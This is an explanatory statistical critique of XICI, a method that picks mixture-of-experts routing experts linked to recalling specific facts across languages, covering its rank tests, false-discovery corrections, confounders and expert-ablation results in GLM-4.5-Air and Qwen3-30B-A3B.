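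The third step subtracts each language's usual weight for an expert:

$$\Delta_{q,\ell}(e) = p_{q,\ell}(e) - \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q} p_{j,\ell}(e)$$

where Q is the number of questions in the dataset. If an expert has an average weight of 0.020 on this question in English and a usual weight of 0.008 in English, the difference is 0.012. Suppose the figures for the *Homo habilis* question in seven languages are as follows.

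| Language | Answer | Weight on this question | Usual weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | right | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Spanish | right | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Indonesian | right | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Bengali | wrong | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Thai | wrong | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Swahili | wrong | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Korean | wrong | 0.009 | 0.010 | −0.001 |

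The expert has a higher weight for Bengali than for Indonesian on this question, but only because the model uses this expert a lot for Bengali in general. After the subtraction, all three languages with right answers have higher values than the languages with wrong answers.

This is XICI's main correction for fluency. It removes an expert's constant preference for a language, but it does not help if the model reads Bengali too badly to identify the topic of a question. In that case, experts that respond to stone tools will rise above their usual level in English and Spanish but not in Bengali, even if they do not help retrieve the answer.

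The prehistory set is better than the other two at filtering out experts that respond to a whole subject rather than to one question. An expert that responds to prehistory in general has a high usual weight throughout that set, so much of its contribution cancels out. ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo cover many subjects, so an expert on a whole subject has a low usual weight there and can look specific to one question.

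### From thousands of experts to at most 25

For each remaining expert, XICI compares the differences in the right languages with those in the wrong languages. It uses a one-tailed Mann–Whitney U test at a significance level of 0.05, which ranks the languages and checks whether the right ones rank higher than chance would explain. In the example, the three right languages take the top three places. This would happen by chance in one of 35 possible orderings, a probability of about 0.029, so the expert passes.

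A rank test does not measure the size of the differences, so an expert can pass even if its weight hardly changes. With more than 4,000 experts to test, many will also pass by chance. XICI therefore adds a magnitude threshold, which requires the median in the right languages to exceed the median in the wrong languages by more than 0.005 for Qwen3-30B-A3B or 0.01 for GLM-4.5-Air. (The text of the paper's first version swaps these two values.) In the example, the medians are 0.010 and 0.0015, and the gap of 0.0085 would be enough for Qwen but not for GLM.

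Small differences in expert use can meet these thresholds. The router selects eight experts per token, and their weights sum to one, so a selected expert's weight averages 0.125. At that weight, a gap of 0.005 means using the expert for one extra token in every 25, and a gap of 0.01 means two extra tokens in every 25. A single word that the model writes in the languages it answers correctly, but not in those it answers incorrectly, could produce such a gap.

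Bandarkar and colleagues link the need for separate thresholds to differences in how the models turn logits into weights. An expert that barely makes the top eight gets a substantial weight under GLM-4.5-Air's sigmoid, but can get very little under Qwen's softmax. Small changes in routing would therefore tend to cause larger jumps in GLM's averages, which would explain why GLM needs the higher threshold.

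If more than 25 experts pass, XICI ranks them by the test statistic and by the size of the difference, combines the two rankings, and keeps the best 25. This cap limits chance findings and keeps the shortlist manageable. Bandarkar and colleagues say most questions don't need it. That is plausible for MultiLoKo, where shortlists average 15.2 experts in GLM and 9.1 in Qwen. On prehistory, however, the averages are 24.0 and 22.8, so most questions there must have reached the cap or come close to it. For those questions, the final ranking may have largely determined which experts were kept.

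### Where the chosen experts are

The average shortlist has 20.4 experts in GLM-4.5-Air and 16.7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.3% of each model's experts. The shortlisted experts are spread fairly evenly over the layers that XICI examines. GLM has somewhat more of them in layers 26 to 40, and its excluded generalists are also most common in the late-middle layers. Qwen has no overall trend, but its counts spike in three separate groups of layers.

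Bandarkar and colleagues take this spread as a sign that recalling a fact involves experts throughout the model. That would fit the redundancy other studies have found in mixture-of-experts models. But experts that passed the tests by chance would also be scattered across the layers, so we can't judge from the spread whether the shortlists are accurate.

Bandarkar and colleagues also report that most experts on a question's shortlist are unique to that question. This is not strong evidence that the experts are specific to one fact, because the candidate pool is large. If we drew 24 experts at random from about 4,200 candidates for each of GLM's 122 prehistory questions, roughly half of the experts on each list would appear on no other list. Switching off one question's experts while asking another question is a much better test of specificity, and they ran that test too.

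### How the researchers chose the settings

The researchers did not choose all of XICI's settings in the same way. They used routing curves, which don't measure whether XICI succeeds, to decide which layers to exclude. For the magnitude threshold, they tried 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05. Low values let through so many experts that the cap applied too often, and high values left too few.

They chose the other two settings partly by switching off the chosen experts and observing the effects. In what they describe as informal exploration, a stricter rule for excluding generalists meant that switching off the shortlisted experts had less effect on the questions they were chosen for, without an equal drop in the effect on unrelated questions. A looser rule increased both effects, which suggests that it let generalists back in. They settled on a rule in between. The drop under the stricter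 rule also suggests that some experts with general functions matter for individual facts, so XICI probably discards some experts that the model uses to recall them.

They tried caps from 5 to 65 with GLM-4.5-Air on MultiLoKo. The effect of switching the experts off levelled out beyond a cap of 25, and only 6.4% of questions reached the cap of 65. Shortlists are relatively short on MultiLoKo, so this test leaves open whether 25 is a good limit for prehistory, where the cap matters more.

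The researchers report no separate set of questions for checking the final settings, so the results probably overstate how well the method works by a little. The two hand-picked settings are unlikely to account for most of the effect, because XICI's shortlists outperform random ones by so much in the ablation tests. Still, anyone who applies XICI to another model will have to choose new settings and should set aside some questions to check them.

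### Why the models answered without reasoning first

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer. Bandarkar and colleagues turned this off, even though models that reason do much better on these datasets, because the reasoning often adds hundreds of tokens to the average of each expert's routing weights. For example, an expert whose routing weights add up to 0.4 over 40 tokens has an average of 0.010. If the model also writes 400 tokens of reasoning without using that expert, the average falls to 0.0009, far below either threshold.

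Averaging only over the question, or over the part of the reasoning where the answer first appears, would get around this, but it would require an assumption about when the model retrieves the fact, which XICI is meant to avoid. The shortlists therefore apply to models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first would succeed in more languages, which would change the two groups being compared, and it might reach the fact through different experts.

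## The statistical test and its false positives

After the filters, about 4,300 experts remain for each question, and XICI runs a one-tailed Mann–Whitney U test on each. The test is simple enough to do by hand, and doing so shows which experts it can detect and how many will pass by chance.

### Counting pairs

Frank Wilcoxon proposed an equivalent test in 1945, and *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (Mann and Whitney, 1947) shows how often each possible result would come up by chance. The test uses only the order of the values, not their size.

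The invented scores below are for one expert and one question asked in 12 languages. The model answers correctly in five of them. Each score is the expert's routing weight on the question in one language minus its usual weight in that language.

| Answer | Scores |
|---|---|
| Right (5 languages) | 0.012, 0.010, 0.008, 0.007, 0.001 |
| Wrong (7 languages) | 0.003, 0.002, 0, −0.001, −0.002, −0.003, −0.004 |

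Pairing every right language with every wrong one gives 5 × 7 = 35 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the right language has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The four highest right scores are each higher than all seven wrong scores, which gives 28 pairs. The lowest right score, 0.001, is higher than five wrong scores and lower than the other two, 0.003 and 0.002. So U is 28 + 5 = 33 out of 35.

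If the expert's use were unrelated to whether the answer is right, the five languages with right answers would be equally likely to take any five of the 12 places in the ranking. There are 792 ways to choose those places. One gives U = 35 (the five languages take the top five places), one gives 34, and two give 33. The p-value is the chance of a U of 33 or more under this assumption, which is 4/792, or about 0.005, well under XICI's limit of 0.05.

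The expert must also pass the magnitude threshold. The median score is 0.008 in the right languages and −0.001 in the wrong ones. The difference of 0.009 passes the threshold for Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.005) but not for GLM-4.5-Air (0.01).

The test is one-tailed, so it checks only for higher scores in the languages where the model answers correctly, and an expert that the model uses more when it fails can't pass. A two-tailed test would check for differences in both directions and would double the p-value here. This matters when there are few languages. With seven observations in total, the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, for the one-tailed test and 2/35, or 0.057, for the two-tailed test. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, a guide for dental researchers, warns that the p-value never falls below 0.05 with seven or fewer observations, but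 this is true only of the two-tailed test.

With larger groups, counting the orderings takes more work, and statistical software often approximates the distribution of U with a normal curve. If the expert is unrelated to the answer, and the groups have n and m languages, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* entry gives the mean and variance of U as

$$\text{mean} = \frac{nm}{2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{nm(n+m+1)}{12}$$

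In the example, the mean is 17.5 and the standard deviation is 6.2. With the usual half-point correction for using a smooth curve, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.007 instead of 0.005. The difference rarely matters, but it does in one borderline case below.

### How the split between languages limits the test

An expert's p-value is smallest when it scores higher in every right language than in any wrong one. Only one set of places in the ranking gives this result, so the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to choose which places the right languages take. The table gives this minimum for 12 languages, the number in ECLeKTic, using exact p-values. Its last column is the share of unrelated experts that would pass at 0.05.

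| Right and wrong languages | Possible orderings | Smallest p-value | Pairs an expert can lose and still pass | Unrelated experts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 12 | 0.083 | cannot pass | 0% |
| 2 and 10 | 66 | 0.015 | 1 of 20 | 3.0% |
| 3 and 9 | 220 | 0.0045 | 4 of 27 | 5.0% |
| 4 and 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | 5 of 32 | 3.6% |
| 5 and 7 | 792 | 0.0013 | 6 of 35 | 3.7% |
| 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 7 of 36 | 4.7% |

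The limits are the same if we swap right and wrong, so no expert can pass the test on a question that the model gets wrong in only one of 12 languages, just as none can when the model gets it right in only one. With two right languages, an expert can pass, but the test is very strict, and one misplaced language is usually enough to make the expert fail. More languages relax these limits. With one right language, the lowest possible p-value is 1/31 (0.032) for 31 languages and 1/42 (0.024) for 42.

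This probably helps explain why XICI returns a shortlist for only some inconsistent questions. Bandarkar and colleagues also ran the method on their 11 English phrasings of each MultiLoKo question, which adds a fourth case.

| Versions of each question | GLM-4.5-Air: inconsistent questions with experts found | Qwen3-30B-A3B: inconsistent questions with experts found |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (English phrasings) | 47 of 76 (62%) | 56 of 125 (45%) |
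| 12 (ECLeKTic) | 134 of 202 (66%) | 99 of 156 (63%) |
| 31 (MultiLoKo) | 125 of 158 (79%) | 102 of 139 (73%) |
| 42 (prehistory) | 122 of 122 (100%) | 124 of 124 (100%) |

The share rises with the number of versions in both models. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the effect of the number of versions is inferred rather than measured. The researchers could check it by counting how many of the 68 ECLeKTic questions without a shortlist in GLM were answered correctly in only one language or incorrectly in only one.

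The smallest possible p-value can't fully explain why some questions got no experts, though. With 31 languages, every split can in principle pass the exact test, yet 33 of GLM's inconsistent MultiLoKo questions got none. The magnitude threshold may have ruled out every expert for those questions, or the software may have approximated the p-values. SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, by default computes exact p-values when one group has eight or fewer values and there are no ties, and otherwise uses the normal approximation. If a program used the approximation throughout, one right language out of 31 would give a p-value of at best 0.0525, which just fails, while one out of 42 would give 0.0495, which just passes. Bandarkar and colleagues don't say which software or calculation they used, so the approximation is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

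The test is most likely to detect a real difference when the model is right in half the languages and wrong in the other half. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore expected questions with an even split to produce the best shortlists, as judged by switching the experts off. They found only a noisy relationship, but shortlists clearly worked much less well when the model was right in more than 80% of languages. They suggest that the model knows these facts more robustly. Having few languages with wrong answers also weakens the test, which could contribute to the drop. But having few languages with right answers should weaken it just as much, and the researchers report no drop in that case. Their explanation is therefore the better one, if the lack of a drop is real and not hidden by noise.

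### Two hundred experts by chance

With a limit of 0.05, an unrelated expert has a 5% chance of passing. That risk is reasonable for one test, but with 4,300 tests for each question, about 215 experts would pass even if none had anything to do with the fact.

The number of false positives depends on the split between languages with right and wrong answers, because small groups allow only certain p-values, and often none is exactly 0.05. With five right and seven wrong, 3.7% of unrelated experts pass the test, or about 157. The share gets closer to 5% with larger groups. In all these cases, the false positives far outnumber the 25 experts that a shortlist can hold.

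These are averages, and the count for a single question could be far from them because the tests on different experts are not independent. The routing weights in a layer add up to one, so if one expert gains weight, others must lose it. Experts in neighbouring layers also respond to similar hidden states. If the split between languages happens to match an unrelated feature of the text, hundreds of experts may pass together, while very few may pass for another question.

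Finding experts for all 122 of GLM's prehistory questions is therefore weak evidence by itself that the method works, because a procedure that tests thousands of experts at the 0.05 level will nearly always return some, unless a later step removes them.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain scans, which they often analyse by running a separate test on each of many thousands of small volumes of tissue. Bennett and colleagues demonstrated it in 2009 by scanning a dead salmon, which seemed to show brain activity until they corrected for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025) argues that people often cite the salmon as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, when the study showed only that researchers should make this correction. Similarly, we should expect many false positives from XICI's rank test without a correction, but this doesn't make the comparison between languages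 worthless.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. For 4,300 experts, the limit would be 0.0000116. No expert could meet it with 12 languages, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0011.

The Bonferroni correction is designed to avoid even one false positive, which is stricter than a shortlist needs. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the proportion of false positives instead. If a procedure selects R experts and V of them are false positives, the false discovery rate is the average value of V/R, counted as zero when R is zero. One use they had in mind was screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads are tolerable but too many would burden the next stage of testing. XICI's shortlists have a similar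 role, because the researchers then test the selected experts by switching them off.

Their procedure has three steps. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest position i at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where q is the false discovery rate we are willing to accept. Then select everything up to position i.

If we run m tests and accept every one with a p-value up to p, we should expect at most m × p false positives. If i tests pass, false positives make up a fraction of roughly m × p / i of them. The procedure picks the loosest limit that keeps this estimate at or below q.

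Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. In one family of 15 comparisons, nine p-values were below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction keeps only the three smallest, so it excludes the comparison of deaths, which has a p-value of 0.0095. That p-value is the fourth smallest, and the limit at position four is (4/15) × 0.05, or 0.013, so Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure keeps the comparison. The fifth p-value, 0.0201, is above its limit of 0.0167, and the later ones are also above their limits.

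Now apply the rule to XICI with 12 languages, six right and six wrong. No p-value can be smaller than 1/924, so position i can pass only if

$$\frac{1}{924} \le \frac{i}{4300} \times 0.05$$

which requires i to be at least 94. The procedure would therefore select either at least 94 experts or none at all. By chance alone, we'd expect only about five experts to separate the two groups perfectly. With three right languages and nine wrong ones, the minimum is 391 experts, and with two and ten it is 1,304. It is hard to believe that so many experts are specific to one fact, so a proper correction would probably leave most ECLeKTic questions without a shortlist.

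The other datasets are much better suited to the correction. If a single expert's scores separated the two groups perfectly, it could remain significant after the correction with five right languages out of 31, or with four out of 42. GLM's usable questions average 14.0 right languages in MultiLoKo and 10.8 in the prehistory set, so the correction would be practical for many of them.

Bandarkar and colleagues cite Benjamini and Hochberg in a footnote to the step that ranks experts when more than 25 pass, but they describe no corrected threshold for passing. Using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only to rank experts has little effect, because it can make different p-values equal but never reverses their order.

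Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also assumes that tests on unrelated experts are independent, which is doubtful here. Even so, the corrected list would give readers a useful comparison. The number of experts that pass the rank test before any other condition is applied would also be useful, but Bandarkar and colleagues don't report it. If 2,000 experts passed for a question, the expected 215 false positives would be a small share of them, but if only 250 passed, most could be false.

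### What the magnitude threshold does instead

Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false discoveries and added the magnitude threshold partly to reduce it. For Qwen, the rank test alone should pass around 200 unrelated experts by chance, but the shortlists for MultiLoKo average only 9.1 experts. So the threshold must remove at least 95% of these chance results, even if every expert on the shortlists is a false positive.

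We don't know how many of the remaining nine are false. The researchers chose the thresholds by counting how many experts passed, without measuring how many passed wrongly. The threshold and the cap of 25 shorten the lists, but a short list can still consist mostly of false positives.

The error rate also varies between questions, because a median based on few languages is noisier than one based on many. Suppose a question appears in 42 languages, the threshold is Qwen's 0.005, and an unrelated expert's scores are normally distributed across languages with a standard deviation of 0.005 (an invented figure).

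If the model is right in 21 languages, both medians are fairly stable. For unrelated experts, they differ by more than 0.005 in the required direction only about 0.4% of the time, so fewer than 20 of 4,300 such experts would pass both conditions. If the model is right in only one language, the median of the right group is that language's score. An expert passes the rank test if that score ranks first or second out of 42, which has a 4.8% chance for an unrelated expert. A score that high will nearly always exceed the wrong group's median by 0.005, so the threshold would remove almost none of these experts, and about 200 would pass both conditions.

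The same threshold can therefore let through ten times as many false positives on one question as on another. False positives should also be concentrated among the more heavily used experts that the generalist filter leaves in, because their use can easily vary by 0.005, while a rarely used expert has little room to vary that much.

A corrected p-value would at least adapt to the split. It is probably best to use both the corrected p-value and the threshold, since the threshold also excludes differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter, and then measure the error rate of the two together.

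### Real differences that have nothing to do with the fact

Correcting for chance would still leave experts whose use really differs between right and wrong languages, but for some other reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that multiple testing is the easier part of the problem for research on AI models. It recommends treating every claim about a model's internals as a claim about cause and effect, and using statistics suited to causal claims. The following analysis covers ways XICI's comparison could go wrong. Bandarkar and colleagues do not report observing any of these failures.

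**Related languages.** The Mann–Whitney test assumes that each language is an independent observation. The earlier routing study by Bandarkar and colleagues found that models route text in related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, much more similarly than text in unrelated ones, even in the middle layers. XICI subtracts each language's usual weights, which removes the similarities that hold for every question but not those particular to one question, such as those caused by a name that Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French all spell the same way.

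Suppose a model answers correctly in those four languages and wrongly in eight unrelated ones. If an expert's four highest scores are in the four correct languages, the p-value is 1/495, or 0.002. But if the scores in those four languages always rise and fall together on this question, they count as a single observation. The chance that one observation out of nine ranks highest is 1/9, or 0.11, so the expert should fail the test.

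**Well-resourced languages.** The p-value also assumes that any group of languages was equally likely to be the right one, but English will be in the right group much more often than Swahili. Subtracting usual weights corrects for this only if a question adds the same amount to an expert's weight in every language, and the effect may well be proportional. Suppose an expert has a usual weight of 0.016 in English and 0.004 in Swahili, and a question raises both by half. The scores are then 0.008 and 0.002, and the gap of 0.006 exceeds Qwen's threshold even though the proportional increase is the same in both languages.

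The spread of the scores may differ too. In the same routing study, Bandarkar and colleagues found that the tokens within a non-English text tend to use more similar sets of experts than those within an English text, especially in the languages with the least training data. An average over such a text reflects fewer distinct choices, so it could vary more from one question to the next. The medical-statistics paper *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that the Mann–Whitney test may give a small p-value when two groups have equal medians but different spreads. The magnitude threshold filters out cases with equal medians, but the p-values would still be unreliable.

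The most serious possible confounder is the wording of the answer. XICI's average includes the answer, so an expert that responds only to the words *Homo habilis* after the model has written them gets more weight in the languages where the model answers correctly.

The effect could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose the sequence has 50 tokens, including the fixed instruction to answer in a few words, and the correct answer takes up four of them. Also suppose that an expert that responds to names of human ancestors gets a weight of 0.15 on each of those four tokens. This adds 4 × 0.15 / 50 = 0.012 to its average, which exceeds the threshold for either model. Adding languages would not help, because the difference is real and a larger sample would only make it more statistically significant.

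The test can select an expert that the model never used on a question. Such an expert has a weight of zero, so its score is the negative of its usual weight, which can differ between the groups. Suppose its usual weight is about 0.001 in each language where the model answered correctly and 0.008 in each language where it answered incorrectly. Its scores are then about −0.001 and −0.008. It ranks higher in every language with a correct answer, and its medians differ by about 0.007, so it qualifies for Qwen's shortlist even though it processed none of the question's tokens. Switching off this expert alone could not change the original answer.

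We don't know how common this is. In the layers that XICI examines, languages share most of their experts, so few experts should have such lopsided usual weights. The problem is also easy to prevent by requiring an expert's median score in the right languages to be above zero, meaning the model used the expert more than usual there. The expert in the worked example would meet this condition, with a median of 0.008.

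### How to get a more reliable shortlist

Most of these problems have known remedies, and several need no further runs of the model because the researchers have already recorded the routing.

A permutation test would measure the error rate that the magnitude threshold leaves unknown. The test would repeatedly shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the languages, rerun the whole selection, including the threshold, and count the experts that pass. If 40 experts pass with the real labels, before the cap, and an average of ten pass with shuffled labels, about a quarter of the 40 are probably false positives. With six right and six wrong languages, there are only 924 possible labellings, so the test could try them all.

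To account for related languages, we can shuffle labels only within each language family, so that Spanish may swap with Portuguese but not with Korean. Every shuffled version then has the same number of right answers per family as the real one. This reduces false positives from language relatedness but makes the test less powerful. With 12 languages in three families of four, and two right answers in each family, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 labellings instead of 924. If the model gets a question right in every Romance language and no other, shuffling changes nothing. This is the correct result, because we can't separate the fact from the language family. We can also shuffle within groups of languages that the model reads about equally well.

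A mixed-effects model would use all the questions at once. For a given expert, it could describe the average weight on question q in language ℓ as

$$p_{q,\ell} = a_\ell + b_q + u_{q,F(\ell)} + c_q\, r_{q,\ell} + \text{noise}$$

Here a is the expert's usual weight in the language, b is the effect of the question in all languages, and u is the effect of the question shared within the language family F. The variable r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so c is the extra weight that goes with a right answer. The model treats the values of c for different questions as draws from one distribution, which pulls extreme estimates from small groups towards the average. It also separates two kinds of expert that XICI could fail to distinguish. If c is high for nearly every question, the expert is associated with right answers in general, and if it is high for only one question, the expert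 is a candidate for that fact. However, routing weights contain many exact zeros, which fit badly with the usual assumption of normally distributed noise.

Fixing the problem with the words of the answer requires a different average. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the routing of the question can't depend on an answer the model has not yet written. Averaging over the prompt alone, up to the marker that opens the model's reply, would therefore exclude experts that only respond to the correct name. It would also miss retrieval that happens while the model is writing, and Bandarkar and colleagues included everything to avoid missing it. Using only the last token of the prompt would make the average noisy. Bandarkar and colleagues rejected this option in their routing study because routing weights depend heavily on a token's type, position and part of speech.

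Alternatively, the researchers could supply the correct answer in every language, including those in which the model fails, and record the routing while the model reads it. The answers would then have the same content in both groups, so the test should no longer flag an expert that merely responds to the name. However, it might also miss an expert that helped to produce the name.

Finally, the researchers could choose experts using half of the languages and check whether the same experts also differ in the other half. If 215 of 4,300 unrelated experts pass the first time, only about 11 of them should pass again at the same limit. Each half must contain enough right and wrong answers, so this check needs many languages and suits the 42-language prehistory set better than ECLeKTic. Each language family should stay within one half, because a Portuguese result that repeats a Spanish one is not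 independent evidence. The check would not expose an expert that responds to the name *Homo habilis*, since that expert would pass in both halves, so it works best combined with an average over the prompt alone.

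## Switching the chosen experts off

A shortlist shows only that the router used certain experts more in the languages where the model answered correctly. To test whether the correct answers depended on those experts, Bandarkar and colleagues switched off all the experts on a question's shortlist at once and asked the question again in every language.

### How to switch off an expert

The most direct method is to set the expert's output to zero, as Engmann and colleagues did. The layer then sums seven outputs instead of eight, which can leave the hidden state unlike anything the later layers received in training.

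Bandarkar and colleagues instead used a method from Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, who developed it to change how models behave, for example to make them rely more on a document in the prompt. It lowers the expert's score before the router makes its selection. Fayyaz and colleagues first subtract the same number from all of a layer's logits, which puts different models on a common scale without affecting the ranking. They then set the score of the unwanted expert e to

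$$s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The expert now ranks last out of 128, so the router passes over it. If it would otherwise have been in the top eight, the expert in ninth place moves up. If not, nothing changes. Bandarkar and colleagues set the logit equal to the layer's lowest one, which has the same effect in practice.

Suppose a layer has five experts and uses three per token, and we switch off expert A.

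| Expert | Logit | Softmax weight: before | Softmax weight: after | Sigmoid weight: before | Sigmoid weight: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.27 |
| E | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Bandarkar and colleagues' formula for the routing weights, switching off an expert preserves the ratios between the remaining weights in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air. Qwen's softmax divides every exponential by the same total, which cancels when the router rescales the selected weights to add up to one. GLM's sigmoid treats each logit separately. In the example, B's weight is 1.65 times C's under the softmax and 1.17 times C's under the sigmoid, both before and after the expert is switched off. Bandarkar and colleagues nevertheless argue that the method is slightly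 less clean in Qwen, because changing one logit alters the softmax over all the experts and so disturbs the ratios. This concern is more relevant to a model such as OLMoE, which does not rescale the selected weights, as Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) note in *What MoE Routing Controls*. Switching off one expert in OLMoE would change the combined weight of the others.

Each remaining expert's share of the output does change in both models. B's share more than doubles under Qwen's softmax but rises by only a fifth under GLM's sigmoid, because A had most of the weight under the softmax. Switching off a dominant expert can therefore disturb a layer more in Qwen than in GLM, though not for the reason the paper gives.

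The ablation also adds D's contribution to the layer's output, so a wrong answer may result from losing something useful from A or gaining something misleading from D. The changed hidden state can also lead routers in later layers to choose different experts, so the effects spread beyond the shortlist.

Switching off the shortlisted experts is a small intervention. A shortlist has at most 25 experts, spread over 35 or 36 layers, so most layers lose one or none of their 128 experts.

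### How many answers the models lost

Bandarkar and colleagues measured the ablation success rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, counting each question in each language separately. They also measured the spurious gain rate, which is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. The rate difference is the success rate minus the gain rate, which penalises a method that merely makes answers more erratic.

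For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in ten of 31 languages. After ablation, it answers incorrectly in five of those ten and correctly in one of the other 21. The success rate is 5/10, or 50%, the gain rate is 1/21, or about 5%, and the rate difference is about 45 percentage points.

The researchers also ran two controls for each question. In one, they switched off the same number of experts, chosen at random from the layers that XICI examines. In the other, they switched off the shortlist for a different question, chosen at random.

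| Model and dataset | Correct answers before | Success rate | Gain rate | Success rate, another question's experts | Success rate, random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, ECLeKTic | 715 | 43.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, MultiLoKo | 1,752 | 50.1% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, prehistory | 1,322 | 47.5% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| **GLM-4.5-Air, all** | 3,789 | 48.0% | 3.9% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
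| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ECLeKTic | 514 | 33.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MultiLoKo | 1,005 | 34.5% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prehistory | 1,017 | 37.6% | 3.4% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B, all** | 2,536 | 35.5% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 4.4% |

GLM lost nearly half of its correct answers and Qwen just over a third, far more than in either control. The loss rate exceeded the gain rate by 44.1 points for GLM and 32.0 for Qwen. Accuracy fell by less than this because both models started with more wrong answers than right ones, so even a low gain rate added many correct answers. GLM's accuracy on these questions fell from about 36% to 21%, and Qwen's from about 27% to 20%, as calculated from the published rates.

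The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "over 40%", which is true only when the two models' results are combined. Together they lost about 2,719 of 6,325 correct answers, or 43%. GLM gave 60% of those correct answers, and Qwen's rate was below 40% on all three datasets.

These rates cover only questions for which XICI found experts. Those are about half of GLM's questions, but based on the accuracy figures in the paper, they account for about 90% of GLM's correct answers, and about 86% for Qwen. Most of the other questions are ones that the models got wrong in every language.

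Bandarkar and colleagues link Qwen's lower success rate to its shorter shortlists. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the prehistory shortlists are nearly the same length in both models (24.0 experts in GLM, 22.8 in Qwen), yet GLM lost ten percentage points more of its answers. GLM's stricter magnitude threshold may select experts that matter more. Its sigmoid also gives replacement experts a larger share of the output, which could do more damage.

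With the chosen experts off, GLM could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions (18%) in any language, and Qwen could no longer answer 38 of 325 (12%). These results are much more impressive if the model originally knew the fact in many languages than if it knew it in only one or two. If each correct answer had an independent 48% chance of disappearing, a fact known in two languages would disappear from both 23% of the time, while a fact known in 14 would almost never disappear from all of them. Splitting the 69 and 38 questions by the number of languages in which the model originally answered correctly would show which case is more common.

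In the paper's illustration, a model names *Homo habilis* as the first toolmaker before ablation. Afterwards, it answers "Hominins" in English, "Palaeolithic" in Polish, *Homo sapiens* in Romanian, and phrases that mean "prehistoric man" and "ancient human" in Arabic and Bengali. These wrong answers are evidently still on topic and in the right language, but they no longer give the specific name. We would expect this if the experts were specific to the fact. However, this is only one example, and the success rate would also count refusals, gibberish and correct answers that the grader failed to recognise as successes.

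### What the controls rule out

The random control shows that the models can usually answer without 20 or so arbitrary experts. Bandarkar and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of results vary between runs, so some of the 4–5% of answers the models lost would have changed anyway.

Using another question's experts is a better test, because those experts have passed the same filters and come from similar layers. It also gives evidence about fluency, because the models tend to answer correctly in the same well-resourced languages from one question to the next. If the shortlists mostly contained experts that help a model read those languages, switching off another question's shortlist should do nearly as much damage as switching off the question's own. It did only about a sixth as much in GLM and a fifth as much in Qwen.

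The prehistory questions make this test stricter if the researchers drew each replacement shortlist from the same dataset, because experts that deal with prehistory in general would then be useful for both the question being tested and the one that supplied the replacements. In this set, switching off a question's own experts removed 47.5% of GLM's correct answers, compared with 8.0% for another question's experts. Most of the effect therefore seems specific to the question.

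But neither control accounts for how heavily the router uses the experts on the question being asked. If the router never picks an expert while processing a question, switching that expert off changes nothing. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives an example from a model with more than a thousand experts in a layer. Blocking one expert associated with geography lowered the probability of geographical words by 23.2%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking an expert associated with cardinal numbers also had no effect, because the router rarely picked it on the test prompts.

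XICI favours experts that are unusually active on the question in the right languages. Suppose the 20 experts on its shortlist have an average routing weight of 0.03 in those cases, while 20 random experts have the typical weight of 0.008. Switching off the shortlist then removes almost four times as much routing weight as the random control does. Using another question's shortlist as a control doesn't solve this problem, because those experts are unusually active on their own question but often not on this one. Some of the gap between 48% and 5–7% could therefore come from the shortlisted experts being more active, regardless of what they do.

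Heavy use alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since OLMoE's performance barely dropped when Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from one of its earlier layers. But that result may not apply to obscure facts, which a model may recall less reliably than it predicts ordinary text. Bandarkar and colleagues could settle this by switching off other experts that the router used equally heavily on the same question, in the same layers.

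Another problem is that XICI chooses the experts and tests them in the same languages. Some experts will be on the shortlist because they happened to be more active in the languages where the model answers correctly, perhaps because of the spelling of a name. They will be active there again when the researchers repeat the question, since neither the question nor the model has changed. Switching them off will then disturb exactly the languages in which a correct answer can become wrong. This can raise the success rate even if the experts have no shared role in recalling the fact.

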